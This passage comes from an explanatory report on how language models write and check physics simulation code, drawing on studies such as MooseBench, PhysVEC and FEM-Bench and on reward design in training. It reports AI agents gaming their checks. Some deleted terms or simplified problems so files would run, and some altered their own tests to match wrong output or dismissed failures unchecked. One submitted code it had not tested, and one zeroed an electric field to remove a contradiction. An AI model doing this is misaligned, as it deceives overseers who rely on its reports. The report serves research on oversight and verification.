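Because sources have a low weight, a file can omit one and still pass. Suppose the list for the box has a time derivative (4), diffusion (3), a sealed boundary (2) and the tablet (0.7). A file without the tablet scores 1 − 0.7/9.7, or 0.93, which is above the 0.85 that Song and colleagues treat as good enough. More items on the list would raise the score further. The checker does detect the omission, so a stricter rule that rejected any file with a missing term would avoid this problem.

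### MooseBench

Song and colleagues used the score to test language models on MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation tasks that they published in 2026. Each task describes a physical situation in ordinary technical language and gives all the necessary values. Experts wrote a correct input file for each task, and the checker extracted the intended equations from that file. More than half of the tasks involve heat conduction or heat in porous rock and soil, and the rest include elastic and permanent deformation.

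The main experiment compared two ways of repairing a model's file. In one, the model received feedback from trying to run the file. In the other, it received a list of differences between the equations in its file and the intended ones. Both methods included the same automatic help with MOOSE's formatting rules.

| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored below 0.85 |
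|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Running the file | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Running the file | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Running the file | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

*Shares of all 220 tasks.*

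When files were repaired using only feedback from running them, 39% to 40% of all files ran but solved the wrong problem. This was about half of the files that ran, so an overseer could infer very little from a successful run. With feedback about the equations, the share of all files that ran but solved the wrong problem fell to 28% to 31%, still about a third of those that ran.

These figures are approximate. A file counted as running if it started to solve the equations before the first error or produced no error within two seconds, so some of these files may have failed later. The cutoff of 0.85 accepts some wrong files, as the tablet example shows, and can reject good ones. In one task, a file by GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.80 partly because the checker read the diffusion rate as text instead of a number.

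Fixing a simulation file in response to errors from running it can make the physics worse. When MOOSE reports that a term refers to an undefined material, the easiest way to clear the error is to delete the term. In one task about an elastic object, the first version had the right stress terms but did not define the material's elasticity. The model deleted the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero.

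Song and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash for files that MOOSE would accept, even if that meant simplifying the problem. On 20 difficult tasks, the number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16. One task was to simulate heat and carbon moving through a two-dimensional piece of steel as it cools in oil. The new file ran, but it simulated only temperature, in one dimension, and left out the oil.

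An output check would miss some of the errors in these files. In one task, air at 20 degrees cools one side of an object, but the model fixed the temperature of that side at 20 degrees. The temperature near that side was wrong by about 80 degrees. An energy balance would still pass, because in both versions the heat leaving through that side equals the heat the object loses. Comparing the boundary conditions finds the error at once.

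### Values hidden in materials

The equation check is much worse at catching wrong numbers. In MOOSE, a term often refers to a material by name, and the value is in another part of the file, sometimes reached through several more references. If a model enters a thermal conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3, the file still has the right terms, but the simulated heat spreads ten times too slowly.

Song and colleagues made 30 pairs of correct and altered files to see how the score responds. All the simulations ran to completion. Altered terms lowered the score, but a file with a wrong coefficient could score close to 1 even when the field it produced was clearly wrong. In a larger sample of 766 imperfect files, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these files scored 0.94 on average.

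They therefore added a second score that compares material values wherever both files state them in a comparable form. The comparison was possible for 176 of 220 files from one experiment, and it flagged 32 that had high scores for their equations. DeepSeek V4 Flash then revised 22 of these files using a list of the mismatched values, and 21 ended up with no mismatches.

Feedback about equations may even draw a model's attention away from the coefficients. In a separate run without the formatting help, feedback raised Sonnet 4.6's average score for terms from 0.750, when it wrote files in one attempt, to 0.906, but its score for coefficients fell from 0.737 to 0.485. The coefficient scores of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell too. Some of the decline may come from the checker, which can fail to read a correct value, as it did with GPT-4.1-mini's diffusion rate. The overall score rose, so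 the decline would not be visible from that score alone.

### Who writes the intended equations?

In normal use, the checker has no correct file written by an expert. Instead, a language model reads the request and lists the intended terms, boundary conditions and values, and the checker compares the code with that list. MooseBench produced its equation feedback this way and used the experts' files only to grade the results.

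If the model omits the tablet from the list, it will probably omit it from the code as well. The list and the code then agree, so the checker reports no error. Song and colleagues found that tasks with accurate lists also tended to have accurate code. Presumably, some of the 28% to 31% of files that ran but solved the wrong problem followed a faulty list, although the published results do not include the number.

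Having a different model write the list made little difference to the average score, which was 0.765 when DeepSeek V4 Flash did both jobs and 0.772 when GPT-5.4 wrote the list for it.

A person could review the list before the model writes any code. This is easier than reviewing the code, because the list is in the language of physics and a simple task has only a few entries. The hardest task in MooseBench, a chain of three chemical reactions, has ten terms and six boundary conditions, which an engineer could check in a few minutes. But a wrong list can sway reviewers, as a tool's wrong unit suggestions swayed the programmers in the earlier study. It may be safer for the reviewer to write down the main terms before seeing the list, then compare the two.

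The method also depends on software with explicit equations. The table of kernels covers 762 of the 766 terms in the experts' files, but the checker leaves any unknown kernel out of the score, so it would miss a mistake there. Song and colleagues applied the method successfully to small samples from four other simulation packages. They expect OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow, would need a different design because it doesn't expose its equations in the same form. The check doesn't test whether the grid is fine enough or whether the solver has reached an accurate solution.

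### Testing quantum simulations by running them

Much research code has no such list of terms, so a checker has to run it and examine the results. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysVEC, a system that does this for simulations of many interacting quantum particles. It also presents QMP-Bench, a set of 100 tasks from 21 published articles. In each task, a language model reads an article and writes code to reproduce one of its figures.

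The first difficulty was getting the code to run. Even after eight rounds of ordinary trial and error, fewer than half of the scripts ran for most combinations of model and topic. PhysVEC has the model write each script as a set of functions, tests each function on its own, and then combines them step by step. With this procedure, all the scripts ran for most combinations of model and topic. The four models in the study, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer among the strongest.

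Once code runs, checking an invariant can catch some errors but not others, as two failures by Claude Sonnet 4 on the same task show. The task was to simulate electrons on a pair of linked chains. One script had the wrong rules for how electrons hop between sites, which made its Hamiltonian, the operator that represents the system's energy, non-Hermitian. The Hamiltonian of a closed quantum system must be Hermitian, which guarantees that every energy is a real number, so an automatic test could reject this script without using the article. The other script had the wrong number of electrons. It simulated a physically possible system, but not the one in the article, so only a comparison with the article could reveal the error.

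PhysVEC runs three physics tests on a script. The first compares the code with a rubric, a checklist that a person has written for the task. The second, called the assertion test, runs the code in situations where physicists know something about the result:

- In small cases, a computer can calculate the exact answer by brute force.
- In symmetric cases, a known symmetry restricts the result.
- In some ranges of the settings, physicists have already derived a formula.

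One of the small cases has two sites and two particles with opposite spins, with no interaction between the particles and no outside force. A particle that can hop between two sites with strength t has two possible energies, −t and +t. Both particles can have the lower energy, so with t = 1 the lowest total energy is −2. PhysVEC sets the script to this case, runs the script and checks that the result is within 5% of −2.

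The third test checks for convergence. The simulation method improves an approximate solution in repeated sweeps along the chain of particles. PhysVEC increases the number of sweeps and other accuracy settings until the result stops changing. A simulation of the wrong system can also converge, so passing this test doesn't show that the code solves the intended problem.

### The wrongly set trap

In one task described by Deng and colleagues, the model Qwen3-Max had to reproduce a figure of 40 particles on a line of 200 sites, held near the middle by a trap whose potential energy rises with the square of the distance from the centre. The model's script had the wrong trap depth and did not rescale the density as the figure required.

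Checking the script against the rubric revealed both errors. After the corrections, the script passed all six assertions. PhysVEC then increased the number of sweeps from 40 to 80, found that the energy had converged, and produced a figure almost identical to the published one.

The assertions could not catch the wrong trap because the rubric came first. The two-site case would have missed it anyway, because it has no trap. The script sets the trap's strength to V = 4A/L², where A is the depth and L is the number of sites. The two-site case sets A to zero, so V is zero even if the model has written A/L² or 40A/L² by mistake. A symmetry test would probably miss the error too, because a trap that is too deep is still symmetric.

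Any test that replaces the settings of the real run with simpler ones has this weakness. It can show that the functions work, but it does little to check the values the script passes to them when it produces the final figure. To catch a wrong trap depth, an assertion would have to use the script's own trap and compare the result with a known result.

Simpler methods also failed on this task, and a general check could have detected one of the failures. A script a model wrote with access to software manuals produced a density that oscillated strongly and was off-centre. The trap is symmetric, so the density should be too, and running more sweeps would also have changed the result. Another script, written without the manuals, made the trap much too deep and squeezed all the particles into a small region. Particles in a trap that deep would behave this way, so the result looks wrong only to someone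 who knows the intended depth.

The evidence for the physics tests is limited. Deng and colleagues ran them on only five of the 100 tasks because of the computation required. With each of the four models, PhysVEC completed more of these five tasks than the simpler methods did, but it also had better programming tests and a rubric that stated many of the correct settings. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the assertions contributed.

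People wrote both the rubrics and the assertions, and Deng and colleagues call automating this work an important next step. If it were automated, a model that misread the trap depth in the article could put the same wrong depth in both the rubric and the code, and the script would pass.

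## Why do wrong results pass a model's own checks?

Wrong results pass a model's own checks mainly because the model tests too few situations, or tests only general properties that many wrong programs share. Sometimes the model builds the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test. Tests written by a second model that hasn't seen the code seem to help, but some wrong programs still pass them.

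### A study of 249 wrong programs

The best evidence comes from finite element analysis, a standard method for calculating how solid objects deform. The software divides an object into small elements and calculates how far the points where they meet, called nodes, move under a load. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked language models to write 17 such programs from detailed specifications. Some simulate metal that stays bent after the load is removed, and others simulate thin plates bending or solid structures vibrating. A program counted as correct only if its results matched those of a reference program on every input in a fixed set.

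Fifteen models first wrote each program five times, in a single response and without running code. Six of them then worked as agents that could run code, test it and revise it. One setting, SimpleAgent, let an agent only run Python or submit, and accepted a submission only if the latest run had ended without an error. The other, OpenHands, is a general-purpose system that also provides files, a command line and internet access.

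When the six models wrote a program in one response, it was correct in 59% of trials on average. Running code raised this to 70% with SimpleAgent and 63% with OpenHands. The agents submitted 926 programs in total, and 249 (27%) were wrong. In all 249 cases the agent had run some checks of its own, unlike in Schwartz's project, where Claude reported checks it had not done.

To find out why those checks had not prevented the errors, Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 of the agents' work records and defined six categories of failure. They then had three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) label every case, with more than one label allowed. The three models chose identical labels in 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145.

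| What went wrong with the checks | Cases | Share of the 249 | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| They covered too few situations | 182 | 73.1% | 0.61 |
| The agent took general consistency as proof | 175 | 70.3% | 0.67 |
| Code and test shared an error | 71 | 28.5% | 0.73 |
| The agent altered the test to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | 0.72 |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 15 | 6.0% | 0.88 |
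| The test was too weak to fail | 11 | 4.4% | 0.55 |

*Agreement is 1 if the three judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.*

The judges agreed less about the two largest categories than about most of the others. They also had hindsight, because they saw the reference program and the inputs on which the submission failed. Once you know a program fails on a skewed mesh, it is easy to say the agent should have tested one. Almost any tests that a wrong program passes are incomplete in some way, so the 73.1% figure is not very surprising.

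Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have misclassified cases, and they report no comparison of the final labels with human ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *FeatureArc*, a study of ordinary software. They also used three language models to label agents' behaviour, and one of the researchers labelled 180 samples without seeing the models' answers. The models' labels about testing matched the researcher's in 89% to 97% of cases. This suggests that model judges can be reasonably accurate, although those labels mostly recorded what an agent had done, which is easier to judge than whether its tests were good enough.

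### Why general properties are not enough

In one task, GLM-5.2 had to simulate the vibration of a three-dimensional structure. It verified that its stiffness matrix was symmetric and that the program handled rigid-body motion correctly, and concluded that the formulation was right. But the program gave wrong answers for a mesh of distorted elements.

A stiffness matrix is a table of numbers that relates the forces on the nodes to the nodes' movements. The simplest example is a single spring of stiffness k with a node at each end. If the nodes move by u₁ and u₂ along the spring, the forces needed to hold them there are

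F₁ = ku₁ − ku₂

F₂ = −ku₁ + ku₂

The matrix has k and −k in the first row and −k and k in the second. It is symmetric because the two −k entries are equal, so moving the second node affects the force on the first exactly as much as moving the first affects the force on the second. The matrix also handles rigid-body motion correctly. If both nodes move by the same amount, the spring does not stretch, and both forces are zero.

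A spring's stiffness matrix is symmetric, and rigid-body motion needs no force, for every value of the stiffness k. If a program uses half the correct stiffness, the spring stretches twice as far as it should under any load, but the matrix still passes both checks. The checks test only how the numbers in the matrix relate to one another, so they miss an error that scales all of them equally.

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Hamdi and colleagues extended, provides a more realistic example. It contains 33 introductory tasks in structural mechanics, along with deliberately faulty programs that a good test should reject. One faulty program swaps the two numbers that describe how strongly a beam resists bending in each direction. The matrix is still symmetric, rigid-body motion still needs no force, and the units are unchanged, so checks of these three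 properties would miss the error. But for the beam in one of the benchmark's tests, the free end would move a third less than it should in one direction and 50% more than it should in the other.

The faulty program has swapped the two values of I, so it fails a test that compares these movements with the textbook formula FL³/(3EI), which the previous section used for the steel rod.

Symmetry is not evidence that a stiffness matrix is correct if the program forces the matrix to be symmetric. The same applies to any property that is true by construction. Mohammadzadeh and colleagues used GPT-5 to develop better instructions for writing these programs, and the resulting prompt suggests averaging the stiffness matrix with its transpose to remove small numerical errors. After that step, the matrix passes the symmetry check however wrong it is.

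### Tests that cover too little

GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same vibration task and tested its program only on a cube with sides of length 1 aligned with the coordinate axes. All its tests passed, but the program failed on the distorted mesh.

A test on a cube like this misses many errors. The program treats each element as a stretched or skewed copy of a standard cube, and describes the stretching and skewing with a 3 × 3 matrix called the Jacobian. For a box lined up with the axes, every entry off the diagonal is zero. If the program swaps the matrix's rows and columns by mistake, the matrix for such a box stays the same, so tests on boxes of any size still pass. The error affects results only when the elements are skewed.

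The swapped beam can go undetected in a similar way. A round or square beam resists bending equally in both directions, so if the tester chose one, even the comparison with the textbook formula would pass. The tester needs a rectangular beam and has to load it in both directions.

The first two categories overlap in 137 of the 249 cases (55%), where the agent both tested too few situations and relied on general properties.

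### Tests that cannot fail

A loose tolerance can make a test useless even when the situation and the expected answer are right. Suppose the true displacement of a node is 0.00001 metres and the test allows an error of 0.001 metres. An answer of zero is off by only 0.00001 metres, so it passes. An answer with the wrong sign also passes, as does one 100 times too large.

On the vibration task, GPT-5.6 Luna used a tolerance larger than the displacement it expected, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed its own check. The program it submitted failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

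The usual remedy is a relative tolerance. A tolerance of 1% of the true value would be 0.0000001 metres here, and all three wrong answers would fail. But 1% of zero is zero, so for a node that should not move, even the smallest rounding error would make a correct answer fail. Testers therefore often combine a relative tolerance with a small absolute one, and they need a rough idea of the answer's size to choose the absolute tolerance.

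One of the faulty programs in the original FEM-Bench always returns zero, which makes it useful for trying out any set of tests. Like the code without a source in the previous section, it passes a test that doubles the input, and it also passes one that reverses the load. It fails a force balance check because the supports of a loaded structure must push back with a force equal to the load, and the program returns zero for that force.

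### When the code and the test share an error

In 71 cases, the agent's expected results depended on the same unchecked assumption or mistake as its program. Kimi K3, for example, had to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it deforms. It misinterpreted one of the material's parameters in both its program and its expected results, so the program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

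A model can easily misread a specification in this way. For example, a specification might give a hardening value of 50 gigapascals, meaning that the stress rises by 50 gigapascals for each unit of permanent strain. If the metal's ordinary stiffness is 200 gigapascals, the stress rises by 200 × 50/(200 + 50) = 40 gigapascals for each unit of total strain, because part of the total strain is elastic. A model that takes 50 as the slope for total strain will write a program that returns 50 and a test that checks for 50. The wrong slope has the same units as the correct one, and the stress curve looks sensible.

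A model's tests catch fewer of the faults in its own code when it has seen that code before writing them. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty solutions that five language models had written to Python exercises, then had each model write tests for its own faulty code. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation, after the code, and 25% when it started afresh with only the task description. Asking a model that had seen the code to reason step by step before writing the tests did not close the gap.

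Both figures are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that were hard to detect. But even a model that starts over may misread the description the same way twice.

### Changing the test, or the code

An agent sometimes has good reason to change a failed test, because the test may be wrong instead of the code. But in 30 cases, the agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to accommodate an error in the code. In one case, Kimi K3 had calculated the correct stress for another hardening metal, but its program gave a different value. Kimi K3 replaced the correct value with a calculation that matched the program's output, and the unchanged program failed three of the benchmark's five checks. Kimi K3 accounted for 10 of the 30 cases but only 37 of the 249 wrong programs.

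Agents can also dismiss a failed test without changing it. In the software study by Wang and colleagues, agents ended 367 stages of their work with a failed test. In 321 of these, the agent declared that the failure was unrelated to its changes or existed before them. It could have checked this by running the same test on the original code, but did so in only 23 cases.

In 15 of the finite element cases, the agent tested one version of the program and submitted another. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna passed its tests on a hardening metal, then changed how the program updates the permanent strain. The new version produced a negative accumulated permanent strain, which is impossible because the total can only grow. A one-line invariant check would have caught this if the agent had run it on the final version. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission as long as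 the latest run had ended without an error, even if that run did not contain the submitted program, so these cases were partly due to the setting.

### What the shares leave out

The percentages cover only failed submissions, so they do not measure how often general consistency checks help. If a check exposes an error and the agent corrects it, the program may end up right and therefore be left out of the sample.

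Suppose agents write 1,000 first drafts, 500 of them wrong, and every agent relies on a rigid-body test. The test exposes 300 of the wrong drafts (60%), and the agents correct them. The other 200 pass the test, and the agents submit them. A researcher who examined only those 200 would find that every agent had trusted a general consistency check, and might wrongly conclude that the check was worthless. To measure how useful the checks were, researchers would have to apply the same labels to the 677 correct submissions and track the errors that agents fixed before submitting.

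Wang and colleagues did compare passed and failed tests, in a study of ten coding agents that each extended features of existing software in several stages. Hidden tests checked whether the new behaviour at each stage was correct. It was correct in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, and in 45.2% of those that ended with a failure. The rate over all stages was 50.4%, so a pass multiplied the odds of correct behaviour by only about 1.1, compared with 1.67 in the earlier example of a check that catches 40% of errors.

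The agents' tests may still have caught many errors. An agent usually fixes the errors its tests reveal and continues until the tests pass, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the tests could not detect. The final pass is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct, even if testing has improved it. An overseer who sees only the final report should give little weight to the statement that all tests passed.

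### Why more tests may add little

Suppose one check catches 40% of errors and another catches 50%. If the checks are independent, 30% of errors get past both (60% × 50%), so the pair catches 70%. If the second check catches every error that the first does, the pair catches only 50% and the first check adds nothing. If the two never catch the same error, the pair catches 90%.

| How the two checks overlap | Errors caught | Confidence after passing both |
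|---|---|---|
| The second catches everything the first does | 50% | 82% |
| They are independent | 70% | 89% |
| They never catch the same error | 90% | 96% |

*The last column assumes that 70% of programs are correct beforehand and that neither check raises false alarms.*

An agent that runs ten tests on the same cube is close to the case in the first row of the table. It would use its time better by identifying errors its existing tests could not detect and writing a test for one of them.

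The number of tests is a poor guide to how many faults they catch, for the same reason. In one of the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the faulty code and reviewed its own tests before finishing. It wrote only 4,374 when it worked from the task descriptions alone, but these caught more of the faults. Both sets ran more than 97% of the lines of code on average, but a test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if its expected answer is wrong.

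### A tester that cannot see the code

Hamdi and colleagues tried dividing the work between two models. One, the coder, writes the program. The other, the tester, receives the specification and a compiled version of the program, which it can run but not read. The tester writes its own tests, keeps them for later versions, and sends the coder written feedback with the names of the failed tests. The coder never sees the test files, which makes it harder to tailor the program to them. Only the tester can approve the final version, so the coder can't change the code after the last test.

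They tried Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in both roles:

| Who did the work | Correct trials | At least one of three attempts correct | All three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, single response | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Astra, single response | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent | 85.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands | 84.7% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
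| Fable 5.1 as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Astra as coder, Fable 5.1 as tester | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |

*The last two columns are estimates from five trials per task.*

Opus 5 was the best of the six single agents, but Astra with Fable as its tester outperformed it on every measure. The improvement is largest in the last column, which matters most to someone who uses the system repeatedly and needs every result to be correct.

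The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tester, because Hamdi and colleagues did not run Fable or Astra as single agents. The ability to run code probably explains part of the gain. For Opus 5, running code in SimpleAgent raised the share of correct trials from 78.8% to 85.9% without a separate tester. When Fable wrote the code and Astra tested it, the share was only about one percentage point higher than when Fable wrote the program in a single response.

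In one case, a tester found errors that the coder had missed. Fable had to simulate a rubber-like material that undergoes large deformations. It checked its first version against an exact solution for uniform stretching, and the largest discrepancy was about 10⁻¹¹. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. After Fable corrected one error, four tests still failed.

Astra then added a translation invariance test that moved every point on the object's boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved by that amount too, because nothing had stretched, but an interior node ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the problem to an incorrect derivative of a shape function.

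Shape functions describe how the points between nodes move when the nodes move. At every point they must add up to 1, so that when all the nodes move by the same distance, the points between them do too. Their derivatives in any direction must therefore add up to zero. If one derivative is wrong, the sum is usually not zero, and the program calculates a strain, and hence a force, even when all the nodes move together and there should be none. After the correction, the program passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the benchmark's own evaluation.

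The check that exposed this error is the same general kind of test as the rigid-body test that misled GLM-5.2. It was useful to Astra because it was one of many tests and Astra did not treat a pass as conclusive.

The testers approved all 170 submitted programs, including 16 that were wrong. Fifteen of the wrong programs were among the 20 submitted for two tasks, both of which require the model to write the formulas for the Specht element, a complicated triangular element for thin plates. Only one of the 150 programs for the other 15 tasks was wrong. The testers' approval was therefore least reliable on the problems that the coder found hardest, where an overseer would need it most.

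### Writing code and writing tests

A model that writes good programs does not necessarily write good tests. Hamdi and colleagues had all 15 models write tests as a separate exercise, without running any code. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it.

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
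| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

Fable wrote the most correct programs but ranked eighth at writing tests. Luna ranked third at writing tests, although nearly half its programs were wrong.

The original FEM-Bench showed a similar gap. In one task, the model had to calculate the load at which a frame buckles, with all the supporting functions provided. Nine of the ten models wrote a correct program, but none wrote a test that accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. In another version of this task, the faulty programs return all zeros or all ones, which almost any test would reject. If the faulty programs in this version are as crude, most of the tests must have failed because they rejected the correct program.

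Mohammadzadeh and colleagues suggest that testing a program demands more explicit reasoning than writing it. A model can write the program by following a known procedure, but to test it, the model has to state what must be true of the result and construct a small problem that would reveal a particular error. They also suspect that models have seen few tests of physics programs in training.

By these rankings, Astra should be the better tester, but the pairing with Fable as tester did better. The difference may be chance, since it was only four correct programs out of 85, three of them on a single plate task. A model's score for rejecting planted faults may also be a poor guide to how well it will detect real ones. For the Specht element, Fable and Astra both wrote tests that caught the planted faults every time, but eight of the ten programs they approved as testers for that task were wrong.

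## What happens when models are trained or selected with invariant checks?

Developers can use checks to choose among a model's answers or to train the model. Both uses can make the answers more accurate, but a pass becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, because both also favour wrong answers that pass. How well training works depends on the check. In one study, rewarding a model for recognisable units and well-formed algebra gave worse results on most tests than rewarding only correct answers. In another, running the model's calculations and testing them against physical laws raised its accuracy considerably.

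### Choosing among sampled answers

A language model often gives different answers to the same question. A program can therefore collect many answers, check each one and keep the best.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, used step-by-step checks to choose among a model's solutions to problems from TPBench, a benchmark that runs from undergraduate to research level. The model wrote 50 solutions to each problem, and a program removed duplicates by comparing their numerical results. An agent based on the same model then checked each step of the remaining solutions. Where it could, it wrote a short script for SymPy, a free algebra program, to redo the calculation. The agent scored each solution ten times, and the solution with the highest average score was selected. If several solutions tied, the model compared them in pairs.

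This method recomputes steps and does not test units or conservation laws. Like an invariant check, though, it works without the right answer.

| How Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was chosen | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model judged its own solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Step-by-step check with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% |
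| Perfect choice | 85.7% | 63.6% |

On the 11 hardest problems, the SymPy check came close to the best possible result, but it got only two more right than choosing the most common answer did. At level 4, it got one fewer right. Across all three models, the published percentages imply that the SymPy check chose correctly in 48 of 86 cases, while the most common answer was right in 42. This is only modest evidence for the check, because the total counts the same problems several times.

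Gao and colleagues report that the agent split a typical solution into about eight steps and ran a script for 83% of them. In a cosmology problem, it caught an average that was wrong by a factor of σ, the standard deviation. It could not verify general tensor calculations or path integrals, which are common in advanced physics, and it sometimes marked down correct solutions for steps it could not check. In 31% of the problems, several different solutions tied for the top score, so the check alone could not be used to choose between them. Zi and colleagues combine a units check with a learned scorer to make a similar choice after every step.

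Using an invariant check to choose among a model's answers works badly when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1 of 50 answers is correct and the check catches 90% of the wrong ones. About 5 wrong answers pass along with the correct one, so a random choice among the passing answers is right about one time in six. Collecting 500 answers wouldn't improve those odds, because about 10 correct answers and 49 wrong ones would pass.

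### Why a pass means less after training

In the kind of reinforcement learning described here, the model writes several answers to each training problem and a program gives each answer a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers to a problem earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 700 are correct, 180 are wrong but pass the check, and 120 are wrong and fail it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and training eliminates the answers that fail. If the remaining answers stay in the same proportion, about 80% of the model's answers will be correct. That is up from 70%, but discarding the failures without any training would give the same result. Every answer now passes, so the check can't raise confidence any further.

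However, the proportions may change. A correct answer and a wrong answer that passes the checks earn the same reward, so the training does not favor the correct one. If wrong answers that pass are easier to produce, the model may produce more of them, and its accuracy could fall below 70%.

A model can also satisfy a check by changing the problem. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* describes a problem in which a ball slides along a horizontal rail and then along a quarter-circle, in a region with an electric field. A language model got the heights wrong and calculated a negative value for the square of the ball's speed, which is impossible. It then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction, rather than looking for the mistake. A reward for physically possible results could encourage this behaviour, unless the check also required the model to use the field specified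 in the problem.

One precaution is to hold back some tests, as Yu did for most of the broken duality claims that models tried to repair.

### Bonuses for units and form

*Physics-R1* compared two rewards for training the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 2,268 physics problems. The plain reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference, within 1% for numbers, and 0 otherwise. The detailed reward has five terms:

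| Term | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | The final answer matches the reference |
| Format | +0.1 | The solution has a final answer in the required box |
| Units | +0.15 | Software recognises every unit it finds in the solution |
| Symbolic form | +0.20 | At least one fraction in the solution is readable as algebra |
| Conservation | −0.25 | The final answer is more than 5% from the value that a balance requires |

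The total can't go above 1 or below −1.

A solution can earn all three bonuses without any correct physics. It could give a speed in kilograms and still get the points for units, and it can get the points for symbolic form just by writing ½ as a fraction. Only the conservation term tests a physical law, and it applies only to problems whose data include a balance. That term checks the final answer, so it acts much like a second, looser comparison with the reference.

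| Benchmark | Before training | Plain reward | Detailed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench (open-ended) | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The plain reward did better on three of the four benchmarks, by up to 8.9 points, and the two were effectively tied on the fourth. They also scored almost the same on multiple-choice questions (78.0% and 78.3%).

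*Physics-R1* illustrates the likely cause with eight answers to a problem whose correct answer is 19.6 newtons. One solution gives 42.0 newtons but earns 0.45 because it has recognisable units and a readable fraction. Another gives 19.8 newtons, just outside the tolerance, but earns only 0.25 because it contains no fraction. All four correct solutions earn 1 because the upper limit cancels their bonuses, so the bonuses only change how the wrong answers rank. Training discourages the answer of 42.0 newtons about half as strongly as it would under the plain reward.

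The extra terms reversed the order of 14.3% of pairs of answers to the same problem, and 87% of these reversals were among wrong answers. *Physics-R1* concludes that the detailed reward taught the model to present wrong answers well. It also argues that the bonuses weaken the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. *Physics-R1* lists experiments that would add or remove single terms but leaves them to later work, so we don't know whether the units term, the symbolic term or some combination caused the harm.

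The detailed reward also had only one training run. Two more runs with the plain reward scored 43.1% and 43.4% on PhysReason, about 11 points above the run in the table, so chance alone can shift this benchmark by more than 8.9 points. The results on the two olympiad benchmarks are more convincing, because the three plain runs scored within about 3 points of one another and all beat the detailed run.

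The comparison also depends on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in the table. When Qwen3-32B graded the same answers, the detailed reward did better on PhysReason (53.5% to 51.9%) and PhysUniBench (56.1% to 52.5%). *Physics-R1* suggests that Qwen3-32B was more lenient and accepted well-formatted near misses, and counts this as further evidence against the detailed reward. But a large increase under Qwen3-32B is not a sign of training on the bonuses. Switching graders raised the PhysReason score by 37.1 points for an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and by 30.3 points for the model trained on the detailed reward.

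### Testing the calculation itself

*Axiomatic World Modeling* got much better results with a reward that tests the model's calculations. The model has to write each solution in two parts. It describes the situation, including the objects, the conditions and the equations that apply, and then sets out the calculation as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The reward is

0.4M + 0.4S + 0.2A

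where M scores the description, S scores the calculation and A scores the final answers.

To calculate M, GPT-4o-mini lists which law the description applies to each quantity, which variables link the equations, and which assumptions each equation needs. A program then measures how closely this list matches one from the reference solution.

A small language model translates the pseudocode into Python, and a checker runs it against about seven tests on average. S is the share of tests that the code passes. Some tests check invariants such as energy conservation. Others check that the intermediate values agree with the result, or that the result changes correctly when an input changes.

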